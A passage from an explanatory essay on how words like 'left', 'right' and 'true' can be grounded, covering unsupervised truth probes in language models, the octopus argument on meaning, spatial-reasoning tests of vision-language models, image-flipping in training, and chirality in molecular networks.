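She could read ▲ as true, ▼ as false and the operation as "and", since "p and q" is true only when both parts are true. Or she could read ▲ as false, ▼ as true and the operation as "or", since "p or q" is false only when both parts are false. Logicians call this duality. Exchanging true with false turns the table for "and" into the table for "or" and vice versa, while the table for "not" stays the same. One therefore has to exchange "and" with "or" as well as true with false to keep the description correct, much as reflecting the cobalt experiment changes the result unless one also exchanges matter with antimatter.

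If the stranger already knows which symbol means "and", the symmetry between true and false disappears. The speaker can also teach her the labels by example, sending "2 + 2 = 4" marked ▲ and "2 + 2 = 5" marked ▼. A true sentence is itself an example of truth and can be sent by radio, whereas a glove, which could serve as an example of left or right, can't.

Yet Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, deliberately did without labelled examples. Language models sometimes produce false answers, and people may be unable to check the answers to hard questions. Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a model had learned about the truth by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Their method works like this:

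1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One version is true and the other is false.
2. Run the language model on both versions and record its activations. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words doesn't dominate.
3. Train a probe, a small formula that turns each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1. The number is meant to be the probability that the version is true.

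Training adjusts the probe to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. If the probe gives p to the "Yes" version and q to the "No" version, the loss for that question is:

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term measures inconsistency, which is how far the two probabilities are from adding up to 1. The second penalises low confidence, since otherwise the probe could give 0.5 to everything. Neither term uses the correct answer.

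Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q swaps the probe's true and false labels. In the first term, p + q − 1 becomes 1 − p − q, which has the same square. The second term becomes min(1 − p, 1 − q)². If the original answers were consistent, then q = 1 − p, so the second term is min(p, 1 − p)² both before and after the swap, and the loss is unchanged.

| Probe's answers | p | q | First term | Second term | Loss |
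|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same, reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| The same, reversed | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

When the answers are inconsistent, the loss is lower for the version whose two probabilities have the smaller total, regardless of whether cats are mammals.

The trained probe sorts answers into two groups without labelling them, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. For their evaluation, they scored both ways of labelling the groups against the correct answers and kept the better score, so the correct answers supplied the label. The probe averaged 71.2 per cent over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct answers. Keeping the better score would raise the average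 for random guesses on 400 questions only from 50 to about 52 per cent, so it can't account for the probe's result.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to label the groups without them. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. If the model can handle "and", whichever group the "and" statement falls into is the false one.

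Because of duality, an experimenter who had "and" and "or" the wrong way round would label the groups in this test backwards and notice nothing wrong. The test therefore relies on the experimenters knowing what "and" means in English. They do, and the models learned from English text, so in this case a description can distinguish "and" from "or".

### Finding the right groups

The label now looks like a smaller difficulty than finding the right feature. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that one would expect every yes-or-no feature, not just truth, to show the same consistency. If a prompt mentions a character who agrees with one of two answers, a probe could sort the answers by that character's opinion and be perfectly consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had already warned that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is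 removed, the most prominent remaining feature may not be the knowledge one wants.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with several methods, including the 2022 probe. They gave a language model school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning.

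Like Burns and colleagues, Canavan and colleagues had to choose which group to call true, and they used the correct answers to do it. None of the techniques they tried was reliable on any of the three kinds of difficulty they studied.

Gloves are easy to sort into two groups by handedness, but hard to label as left or right by description alone. With true and false statements, the hard part is the grouping. If a probe had grouped statements by truth, finding "2 + 2 = 4" in one group would be enough to label both. If the probe made occasional mistakes, a handful of such statements would be enough.

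Labelled examples can also help with the grouping. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a truth probe trained on four labelled sets of 354 statements, about cities and about translations from Spanish, with their negations. The probe ranked every true statement above every false one, among both affirmative and negated statements. Without negations in the training data, a probe might learn to detect the word "not".

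But people can label only statements whose truth they already know, and the hope was to judge statements whose truth they don't know. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Labels from easy cases sometimes carry over to harder ones, but not reliably.

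### When a structure can label itself

If a structure is asymmetric and the learner has access to it, she can learn from a description of it which word goes with which thing. If a symmetry of the structure exchanges two things, no description of the structure can label them, so someone has to provide a sample or add a relation that breaks the symmetry.

For a description to work, the structure it describes must be asymmetric and the learner must have access to it. The colour-blind learner can't use a description of the colours that other people see, just as the learner in the closed room couldn't use the fact that most people write with the right hand. Both descriptions are true and asymmetric, but neither learner has anything to match them to.

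The asymmetry also has to be detectable to be useful. Detecting a slight one takes a lot of data, which is why the stranger has to count so many kaon decays. A few hundred colour ratings wouldn't be enough for the learner either, because careless answers could hide the irregularities that distinguish one shade from another.

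## What a system trained only on text can know about left and right

Unlike the learner on the telephone, who had two hands but had never heard the word "left", a language model trained only on text has no hands but may have been trained on millions of sentences that contain the word. These sentences connect "left" with many other things. The 9 on a clock face is on the left, and so is the stem of a printed b. Most people's hearts lie towards the left. Cars in England keep to the left, and a ship's port side is on the left of someone facing the bow.

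A system can combine such sentences to answer questions that nobody has written about. Suppose a clock hangs on the north wall of a room, and someone asks which number is nearest the east wall. A person looking at the clock faces north, so east is on her right. The 3 is also on her right, so it is the number nearest the east wall.

If x runs east and y runs north, a person facing the direction (a, b) has (−b, a) on her left and (b, −a) on her right. Her left is therefore west, (−1, 0), when she faces north, (0, 1), and east, (1, 0), when she faces south, (0, −1). The sentence "west is on your left when you face north" is enough to establish which formula gives left, and arithmetic then gives every other case.

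Text thoroughly settles which things are grouped together. The words "left" and "right" are also not interchangeable within the text the way i and −i are in arithmetic. If someone swapped the two words throughout an encyclopedia, it would describe most people as writing with their left hand, and "human rights" would become "human lefts".

Text even contains a good deal of geography. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, recovered large-scale maps from patterns of word use. A map drawn from distances alone could come out as a mirror image. A sentence like "Lisbon is west of Madrid" shows which end to mark "west", but someone with no other help could still draw that end on the wrong side of the paper.

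### The same text in a mirror-image world

Suppose an engineer connects a text-trained system to a camera in a plain room. For each object in view, the camera supplies two numbers: its height in the picture and its horizontal position, from −1 at one edge to +1 at the other. The system could take a ball at −0.8 to be near the left edge or near the right edge, and every sentence in its training would fit both choices.

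If the camera also showed a clock, and the system could recognise one, it could work out which side is left from the position of the 9. But the clock would then be a shared sample, like the heart in the telephone example.

People on the mirror-image planet from Cutter's puzzle write the same sentences as we do. Their print runs from right to left, but a computer stores text as a sequence of numbers that stand for letters or pieces of words, and that sequence is the same on both planets. If engineers there ran the same training program with the same random choices, they would get a language model identical to ours, even though the people who wrote its training text use "left" for the side we call right.

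Only reports of the cobalt experiment might describe a physical difference between left and right. A large enough collection of text therefore includes a description that fits only one side, but a system trained only on text couldn't use it without some way to observe the wire in the experiment.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument that text alone isn't enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents those expressions can evoke. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it usually concerns something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained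 only on form cannot learn meaning in this sense.

In Bender and Koller's story, A and B live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. He has never seen the things they write about, so he couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

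The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, he can't build one, but his reply, "Cool idea, great job!", is convincing enough. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has picked up, he has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller conclude that A had been supplying the meaning of his replies by interpreting them as she would have interpreted B's.

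Suppose A instead asks whether the cave is to the left or the right of the stream as she runs uphill. If B has often mentioned that it is on the left, the octopus can send "left" and save her life. He doesn't need to know which direction the word means, because A does. If he came ashore beside the stream himself, he wouldn't know which way to go.

The learner on the telephone can recognise hands, stones and doors, and lacks only one yes-or-no answer, whereas the octopus can't recognise anything that A and B discuss. The octopus argument therefore applies to nearly every word in the language and doesn't depend on symmetry. The mirror-image problem would remain even for a creature that could recognise everything else.

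Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on Java programs couldn't learn what the programs do. They discuss the objection that public collections of Java code include tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input. They accept that a system might learn from these tests if its developers had equipped it to interpret them, but they count this as partial grounding. Left and right are different because text can contain examples of what a program does but can't contain a left-handed object, such as a glove.

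### Words that keep their reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend a different view of what text supplies. They start from the causal-chain theory of reference, which holds that a word's history in a community determines what it refers to, regardless of what the person using it knows.

The paper's main example is Luke, a student who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. This is because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would not be saying anything about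 anyone.

If a person who can't tell elms from beeches points to an elm and calls it a beech, she says something false, so "beech" refers to beeches when she uses it. By the same reasoning, the learner who named the wrong wrist to her doctor also said something false.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the word "left" in a language model's output may refer to the left simply because people used it that way when they wrote the training text. This history may be enough even if the model has no access to it. They are answering the skeptical argument that a language model receives only form, and that form doesn't determine what words refer to.

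Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. It depends on whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. Membership might require drawing the inferences that others draw from a word. Language models may meet that requirement, since connections between words are what they learn best. Membership might also require an intention to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have even an implicit intention of this kind, and warn against asking more of it than we ask of small children.

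Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, try to explain how a system's words can refer even if the system doesn't belong to a linguistic community. They argue that a word in its output can refer derivatively, through a causal chain that leads back to the original text. On their account, even when a program prints single words at random, in proportion to how often they occur in its source, the word "Shakespeare" in its output refers to Shakespeare.

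The word "left" can plausibly refer to the left even when its source doesn't belong to a community of speakers, as on a road sign that reads "Keep left". But if even a program that picks words at random can achieve reference, then reference requires very little, and a system's use of "left" to refer to the left is no evidence that the system can do anything with the word.

### How much of the dispute remains

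The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bender and Koller ask what a system can learn, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask what its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen point out this difference themselves. The octopus took the word "coconut" from B, and in his messages it may refer to coconuts even though he couldn't find one on a beach.

The case of the two identical language models, ours and the one from the mirror-image planet, completely separates what "left" refers to from which side a system recognizes as left. If words keep the reference their communities gave them, "left" refers to opposite sides in the two systems. But if both are connected to the camera in the plain room and asked for the ball on the left, they will choose the same ball, so one of them must be wrong. Nothing inside either system could explain why one is right and the other wrong, because the two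 are internally identical.

So a text-trained system's "left" can refer to the left even though the system can't recognise the left side of a picture. Whether it understands the word is still disputed. Bender and Koller's definition sets a high standard, since the intent behind "turn left" concerns an actual direction. But the learner on the telephone can't identify that direction either, and she can still ask sensible questions about it. Failing to recognise left therefore doesn't by itself show that a system doesn't understand "left".

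A defender of the octopus argument should therefore rely on how much the octopus lacks. People can borrow the word "elm" from experts because they recognise trees, leaves and many other things, but it is less obvious that anyone could borrow an entire language. Mandelkern and Linzen try to make that believable with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it fluently and writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably agree that his words refer to things outside. They may be less sure that he knows what a coconut is, and if someone let him out and told him to turn left, he would have to ask which way left is.

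### Twenty solved examples

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested how well older text-trained models could describe positions after being given examples. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 and four versions of the much smaller GPT-2. They showed each model small grids of zeros containing a single 1, such as a row reading 0 0 0 1 0, and asked for the word that described the position of the 1. The possible answers were "left", "right", "up", "down", "top" and "bottom". Before each question, the prompt gave 20 grids with their answers.

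The language models' training data might have included similar grids from the web, with the correct words beside them. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also ran the test with the paired words swapped, so that the examples called a 1 at the right-hand end "left". They compare this to being lost in the woods and having somebody point east and tell you it is north. You would reason correctly from that mistake if you concluded that south is to the west. In another version they assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations between them.

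| GPT-3's correct answers | Usual words | Words swapped | Words at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, words that appear in the examples | 45% | 44% | 16% |
| Words that don't appear in the examples | 28% | 27% | 13% |

Guessing among the six words would be right about 16 per cent of the time, and the smaller models did no better. GPT-3's scores weren't high, though a grid with one mark doesn't seem to distinguish "up" from "top".

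The first two columns show that GPT-3 did equally well with either labelling, which matters more than how well it did. We would expect this if its training had supplied the relation between "left" and "right" and the prompt had supplied the labels. The lower row shows that examples of some words also fixed the labels of others to some extent, just as labelling one glove fixes the labels of the rest.

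However, the grids aren't quite a sample of left and right, because GPT-3 receives the characters in order. A person sees the 1 on one side of the row, but for GPT-3 it comes early or late. In effect, the examples taught GPT-3 to call early positions "left". In this respect the row is like the picture that the speaker on Earth sent as pulses.

### What written tests can measure

Researchers have since written much harder spatial tests, but no text-only test can show whether a system has attached "left" to the correct side, because examiners on the mirror-image planet would set the same questions and accept the same answers. These tests measure whether a system keeps its spatial relations consistent.

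In *SpatialText*, Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) tested what they describe as state-of-the-art models on written descriptions of about a hundred real rooms and 80 computer-generated scenes. The models were good at retrieving stated facts and reasoning with compass directions, but much worse with left and right, clock-face directions such as "at 3 o'clock", and changes of viewpoint. Jiang and colleagues think the models relied on which words commonly occur together. However, when Cohn and Blackwell (2025) tested 28 models on compass directions in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, even those trained to reason at length before answering weren't reliable on every question.

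Left and right are harder than north and south because a system has to update the direction the person in the room is facing, (a, b), every time they turn, and then work out left and right again. Mistakes in doing this are errors about the person's frame of reference, not about which side the words "left" and "right" name.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, looked inside two small language models from 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. They set three kinds of multiple-choice problem in English, Chinese and Arabic. One kind gives relations such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C" and asks about A and C. Another asks for the result of turning, reflecting or changing viewpoint. The third gives a starting point and a list of moves. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any steps. These are the English results for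 200 problems of each kind:

| Model | Relative position | Orientation | Following moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 50% | 23% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned to follow instructions | 49% | 28% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned to follow instructions | 4% | 2% | 2% |

An and colleagues describe the orientation scores as near chance, but Llama's scores are so far below chance that it probably failed to answer in the required form. Larger models that write out their reasoning might do much better.

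An and colleagues trained probes to estimate the spatial facts from the models' activations, and scored the estimates on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average. For relative position in English, the best probe scored 0.38 for Llama and 0.37 for the tuned Qwen model. So Llama's activations carried about as much of this information as Qwen's, although Llama answered hardly any of the questions correctly. For orientation, the probes scored about zero in both models.

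The successful probes show that some patterns of activations are connected with the word "left", but not that the models had identified which side of a room is left. As with the probe for truth, a reversed probe would fit equally well, and the experimenters choose between the two when they label the training examples.

### Matching two systems without a dictionary

Researchers can sometimes match two systems without labelled examples, as they did with colour ratings. Many search programs turn each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two programs usually produce lists with nothing obvious in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called vec2vec that translates one program's embeddings into the other's. It uses a million passages embedded by each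 program, with no passage in common, so it has no matched pairs to learn from.

The method trains a translator to satisfy several conditions at once:

1. The translated embeddings should look like genuine ones. A second program tries to tell them apart, and training continues until it has difficulty.
2. An embedding that makes the round trip into the other program's lists and back should return nearly unchanged.
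3. Embeddings should be as similar to one another after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues then tested the translator on new passages, checking whether each translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others. Between programs trained only on text, it was closer in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. It hardly ever was when they left out the condition about similarities or the one about round trips.

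The symmetry argument explains when a method like this can work. Suppose some transformation T of the second program's embeddings preserved all their similarities and left the whole collection looking the same. One could then apply T after every translation and undo it before translating back, and all the conditions would hold as well as before. The method could not choose between the original translation and the altered one. It succeeds because the collection has no such symmetry, or at least none large enough to matter, since people write more about some subjects than others, and some subjects have many close neighbours while others have few.

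Because training is unstable, Jha and colleagues trained several translators from different random starting points and kept the best. If the collection had been symmetric, different starting points could have produced different translations that met the conditions equally well, and only someone who knew the correct answers could have chosen between them.

Such a method could probably match "left" in one text-trained system to "left" in another, because English uses "left" and "right" so differently. "Right" also means "correct", for instance. If the distance from "correct" were 2 for "right" and 5 for "left" in both systems, matching each word to itself would give no mismatch, while swapping them would give a mismatch of (2 − 5)² + (5 − 2)² = 18. These numbers are invented, but the method could use thousands of such differences in two systems trained on ordinary English.

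However, this only matches one word to another, and it's possible that neither system connects its word to a side. Bender and Koller see a possible difficulty for their thesis. Programs had begun to translate between languages after training on separate collections of text in each, and if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to show that meaning can be learned from form. They suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. For "left", at least, they are right that translation proves little, because two systems could translate the word perfectly without either being able to find the ball on the left.

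Translating between two systems' embeddings may involve a reflection. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embeddings with linear transformations, which include both rotations and reflections. Such a reflection would apply to lists of numbers, and it has no bearing on which side of a room either system would call left.

### Matching words to photographs

A method could settle the mirror-image choice only by matching text to something that has sides. Bender and Koller imagine a system trained on English text and, separately, on a large collection of uncaptioned photographs. They think it would be "patently unfair" to ask this system questions about a picture, because nothing in its training connects the words with the photographs. The success of vec2vec weakens that reason, since it shows that a method can sometimes match two collections by their structure alone.

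Whether this could work for left and right depends on the photographs. If the collection contained the mirror image of every photograph, reflecting them all would leave the collection unchanged, and a system couldn't work out which side to call "left" however much data it had. Ordinary photographs aren't balanced in this way. Most people writing in them use their right hand, the clocks all run the same way, and shop signs read from left to right. People have written about all of these facts. If a system attached "left" to the wrong side, most writers in its photographs would appear to be left-handed, which would contradict the text.

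Aligning text with photographs without paired examples could in principle settle which side the word "left" names, by using the lopsidedness of human bodies, habits and manufactured things. This would still rely on shared samples, because the photographs show the same world that the text describes. If the photographs came from a mirror-image planet, the same method would attach our word "left" to the side we call right.

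The vec2vec results don't show that this works in practice. Jha and colleagues tried CLIP, a system that handles both images and text. The correct target was the closest match in anywhere from almost none to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the other program and the direction of translation. But they used CLIP's embeddings of written passages, not of photographs. CLIP had also learned from captioned pictures, so people had already supplied the pairs that the method is supposed to do without.

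A test with photographs would need to detect fairly slight differences, since most of what a picture shows is just as likely to appear the other way round. The experimenters would also have to check whether the image system was trained on randomly flipped pictures. Engineers often flip pictures to get more variety from the same photographs, but this would remove the evidence needed for the alignment.

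## Giving left and right to machines that see and move

Engineers usually train a system on pictures with captions rather than leave it to match words to photographs by itself. A caption such as "the cup is on the left of the plate" labels one side of a particular picture, much as an adult labels a child's hand by tapping it. The caption's writer and the system both have the picture, so it is a shared sample.

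### Captions as samples

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) reduces this kind of lesson to a simple form. Each picture is a row of ten cells, two of which contain objects represented by numbers. The caption reads, for example, "17 is on the left of 19". One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together, and dissimilar otherwise.

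Five of the 20 kinds of object never appeared in a pair during training. The trained networks could still pick the correct caption for a picture of two of those five, so they had learned more than a list of pairs. A network that treated both ends of the row alike, like Corballis's symmetric machine, couldn't have done this. Yamamoto and colleagues found that one part of the picture network gave more weight to whichever object was further right. When they removed the effect of position on this weighting, the network correctly identified the object on the left only about half the time.

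The captions also determined which end of the row counted as left. Swapping "left" and "right" in every caption should not have changed how well the networks learned, because reversing every row turns one set of training examples into the other.

Full-sized vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, seem to rely on position in a similar way. The software divides a photograph into a grid of patches and labels each patch with its row and column. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) reversed the column numbers without changing the photograph, so four columns numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 would become 3, 2, 1, 0.

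Three models then answered questions about left and right as they do for a truly mirrored photograph in 84 to 93 per cent of cases. Some of this effect is due to disruption, because when there are only two possible answers, any confusion can produce the opposite one. So Cui and colleagues also shuffled the column numbers at random. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer more often than shuffles that kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points. The column numbers therefore help determine which side these models call left, though shuffling them also causes other errors.

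The stranger who received fifteen pulses couldn't tell which side to fill each row from. A vision-language model doesn't have this problem because engineers agree on which side of a picture comes first, and caption writers see pictures displayed that way round.

### Mirroring the pictures but not the words

Randomly mirroring training pictures can prevent a system from learning left and right from their captions. Suppose 1,000 captions correctly say that a cup is on the left of a plate, and a program mirrors each picture with a probability of one half but leaves the caption unchanged. About 500 captions are now false, and "left" appears with cups on the right as often as with cups on the left. If the program had mirrored only a tenth of the pictures, about 900 captions would still be true, and a system could learn from that majority.

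*SIGMA* (2026) reports this mistake in the training of a system that finds the edited part of a picture from a written instruction. In 5.7 per cent of the samples, the instruction contains a word such as "left" that can become wrong when the picture is flipped. Flipping half of these samples spoiled about 2.9 per cent of the whole collection. When the engineers stopped flipping samples of this kind, the system's results matched people's markings more closely on both test collections.

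The mistake could do more harm in medicine. *Medical Vision Language Pretraining* (2023) warns that if a report describes disease in the left lung, flipping the scan can make the report false. A program could swap "left" and "right" whenever it flips a picture, but a simple swap would turn "the dog left its bowl" into "the dog right its bowl". *Augment the Pairs* (2023) recommends not flipping a picture if its caption contains "left", "right" or a variant such as "leftmost".

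Flipped pictures can also be useful in training. *SVQA-R1* (2025) starts from the requirement that mirroring a picture should change the answer to a question about left and right. This helps a system group examples by side, but can't teach it which side is called "left". As with the numbers on the two piles of gloves, a system that reversed all its answers would meet the requirement equally well, so the training still needs some correct answers.

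Random flipping doesn't always destroy the label completely, because some photographs look wrong when mirrored. If shop signs read backwards, a system could work out that the caption's "left" now means the right-hand side. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how often this is possible. They mirrored 700,000 Instagram photographs of people and trained a network to tell the originals from the mirrored copies.

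| Training and test photographs | Correct on Instagram | Correct on Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures, reduced in size | 92% | 57% |
| Random crops | 80% | 59% |
| Random crops, no visible text | 74% | 55% |

The network scored 92 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but its score is misleading because it was partly detecting traces that file compression leaves near the edges of a picture. Cropping removed the most obvious traces. In pictures without text, the network relied on cues such as watches, shirt collars and the way people hold phones. Lin and colleagues point out that hands alone help little. A right hand is chiral, but left hands appear in photographs about as often, so mirroring the whole collection hardly changes it.

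These results also bear on whether a system could match text to photographs without captions. Pictures of people are often asymmetric enough to show whether they have been mirrored. On the more varied pictures from Flickr, the network did little better than chance. It also learned from pictures that the experimenters had labelled as original or mirrored, which is easier than finding the difference without labels.

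Flipping pictures is usually harmless, because a cat facing left is still a cat when it faces right. But *Heterogeneous Contrastive Learning* (2020) notes that one common kind of training uses flips to push a network to give a picture and its mirror image similar internal descriptions. If the two descriptions became identical, nothing added later could be used to distinguish a b from a d.

### Networks that ignore reflection by design

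Some networks for chemistry can't distinguish mirror images because they receive only the kinds of atom in a molecule, the distances between the atoms and the angles they form. As with the figure of rods, these are the same for both mirror-image forms. *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) adds that if a network like this generates new molecules, it will produce the two forms at random. This can matter a great deal in a drug, because the two forms may affect the body differently.

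Chemists label many handed molecules by looking at an atom with four different neighbours. They rank the neighbours, mainly by atomic number, and turn the molecule so that the lowest-ranked one points away from them. If the path from the first to the second to the third runs clockwise, they label the atom R, and if it runs anticlockwise, they label it S.

DimeNet++, a network that uses only distances and angles, had scored 65.7 per cent at telling R from S, which should have been impossible. Weaver and Lupo Pasini (2025), in *Chi-Geometry*, suspected that something else in the data was correlated with the labels. If a certain combination of atoms was R more often than S, for example, a network could do better than chance by recognising the combination, just as someone could guess that a hand holding a pen is a right hand.

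So they generated artificial structures with random positions and random kinds of atom. DimeNet++ still identified every atom that wasn't a handed centre, but it correctly labelled 51 per cent of the R atoms and 49 per cent of the S atoms, averaged over ten runs. The figures add up to 100 per cent, as expected from a network that can't distinguish R from S. If it labels a share p of handed atoms "R" regardless of their handedness, it will be right about p of the R atoms and 1 − p of the S atoms.

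A network that kept track of reflection did far better, scoring 95 per cent for R and 99 per cent for S when the immediate neighbours determined the answer. Weaver and Lupo Pasini gave another network the atoms' positions, which contained the information it needed, but it didn't learn to use them and scored only 58 per cent for R and 42 per cent for S.

One simple way for engineers to add the missing information is to use torsion angles, as *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations* (2021) does. If you look along the middle bond of a chain of four atoms, the torsion angle is how far you turn from the near bond to the far one. A mirror reverses the direction of the turn, so the angle changes sign.

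Ignoring reflection does no harm when the answer is the same for both mirror-image forms. *GSF-χ* (2026) gives an example from a spectrum that compares how a molecule absorbs left- and right-polarised light. The two forms have the same number of peaks at the same positions, so a network that ignores reflection could predict these. But peaks that point up for one form point down for the other, and the network couldn't predict which way they point for a given form.

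### What a test score reveals

A vision-language model that sorted pictures correctly but swapped the words "left" and "right" would score close to zero on a two-choice test, so a score near 50 per cent means something else has gone wrong. Before training on labelled pictures of hands, several models scored about 50 per cent on left and right in *HandVQA* (2026), a test of the positions of parts of a hand. They did no better on above and below, so their difficulty wasn't specific to mirror images. The training raised their scores sharply.

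Stronger models do better in ordinary scenes. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 was right about 76 per cent of "left of" relations and 83 per cent of "right of" relations in *SpatialChain* (2026), which has over 300 examples of each. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) compares older and newer models on the same 500 questions, of six kinds. These are the scores for two of the kinds:

| Model | Relative position | Rotation |
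|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.3% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.8% | 72.3% |

The relative-position questions aren't all about left and right. There are only about 83 questions, so the last two models differ by a single one. Still, a model that swapped "left" and "right" couldn't score above 90 per cent unless very few of the questions used those words.

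Cui and colleagues found that most of the errors that remained in their tests gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. A model making this error places the cup to the left of the plate and the plate to the left of the cup. This pattern is also evidence against swapped labels, which would make both answers wrong but consistent with each other.

A test of grouping doesn't have to use either word. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) adapts a task in which young children see an object and have to find the identical picture among mirror images of it. A model could pass this test even if its training data never included the word "left".

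### Whose left the question means

Other errors come from the frame of reference. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models with COMFORT, a set of pictures and questions. In some of the pictures, a basketball lies near a car or another object with a front, and a woman stands nearby. The question might be whether the ball is to the left of the car from the camera's viewpoint, the woman's or the car's own. From one picture to the next, the ball moves round the car in steps of 10 degrees.

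Lee and colleagues also tested the models' use of "left" and "right" on a simpler set of pictures, with two balls and only the camera's viewpoint. For each model, they measured how far its answers were from the correct meaning of "left" and from the reversed meaning, with 0 for a perfect fit. GPT-4o's error was 24 for the correct meaning and 81 for the reversed one. Six of the nine models fitted the ordinary English use of the words, three fitted no convention clearly, and none had swapped the two words.

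But when the question specified the woman's or the car's viewpoint, all nine models did little better than chance. GPT-4o was right 78 per cent of the time when asked about the same scenes from the camera's viewpoint. So it had attached "left" to the correct side of the picture but couldn't reliably identify left from another viewpoint.

These models are old, but newer tests find similar errors. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can tell what a monkey sees on a card when the card faces the camera and the monkey is on the opposite side. The answer requires rotating the card 180 degrees. Of 103 models, 91 per cent scored below 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four answers, and about three-quarters of the errors repeated the camera's view. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) prints a few answers from newer models.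 In one picture, the left side of a person's body faces the camera. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered that it was the person's back, a mistake that didn't swap left and right. One selected picture isn't enough to rank the two models.

A mistake about the frame of reference can look exactly like a swapped label. When English speakers say that one ball is to the left of another, they mean their own left. According to Lee and colleagues, Tamil speakers usually rotate the viewer's directions by 180 degrees, as though the second ball were a person facing the speaker, which puts its left on the speaker's right. GPT-4o followed the English convention even when the question was in Tamil, so a Tamil speaker might think it had confused the words for left and right.

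Engineers can correct such errors with written rules if the model already knows which side is left. *ZoomGain* (2026) tells its models to use the viewer's left for the positions of objects and a person's own left for parts of the body. It adds that when someone faces the camera, their right hand appears on the viewer's left. A speaker could give these rules by telephone, but they would be useless to a learner who didn't already know which side was which.

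### Three signs in an imaginary robot

A robot that moves has to connect "left" to its controls as well as to its camera images. For example, a hypothetical robot could have one camera and one motor for turning, and its computer could use +1 and −1 to represent the two sides.

Write +1 for the robot's actual left and −1 for its actual right, and write the word "left" as +1 and "right" as −1. Three signs, each +1 or −1, describe how the engineers connected everything:

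- The camera turns a ball on side x into the internal code s × x.
- The word u corresponds to the internal code w × u.
- The internal code c makes the motor turn the robot towards side m × c.

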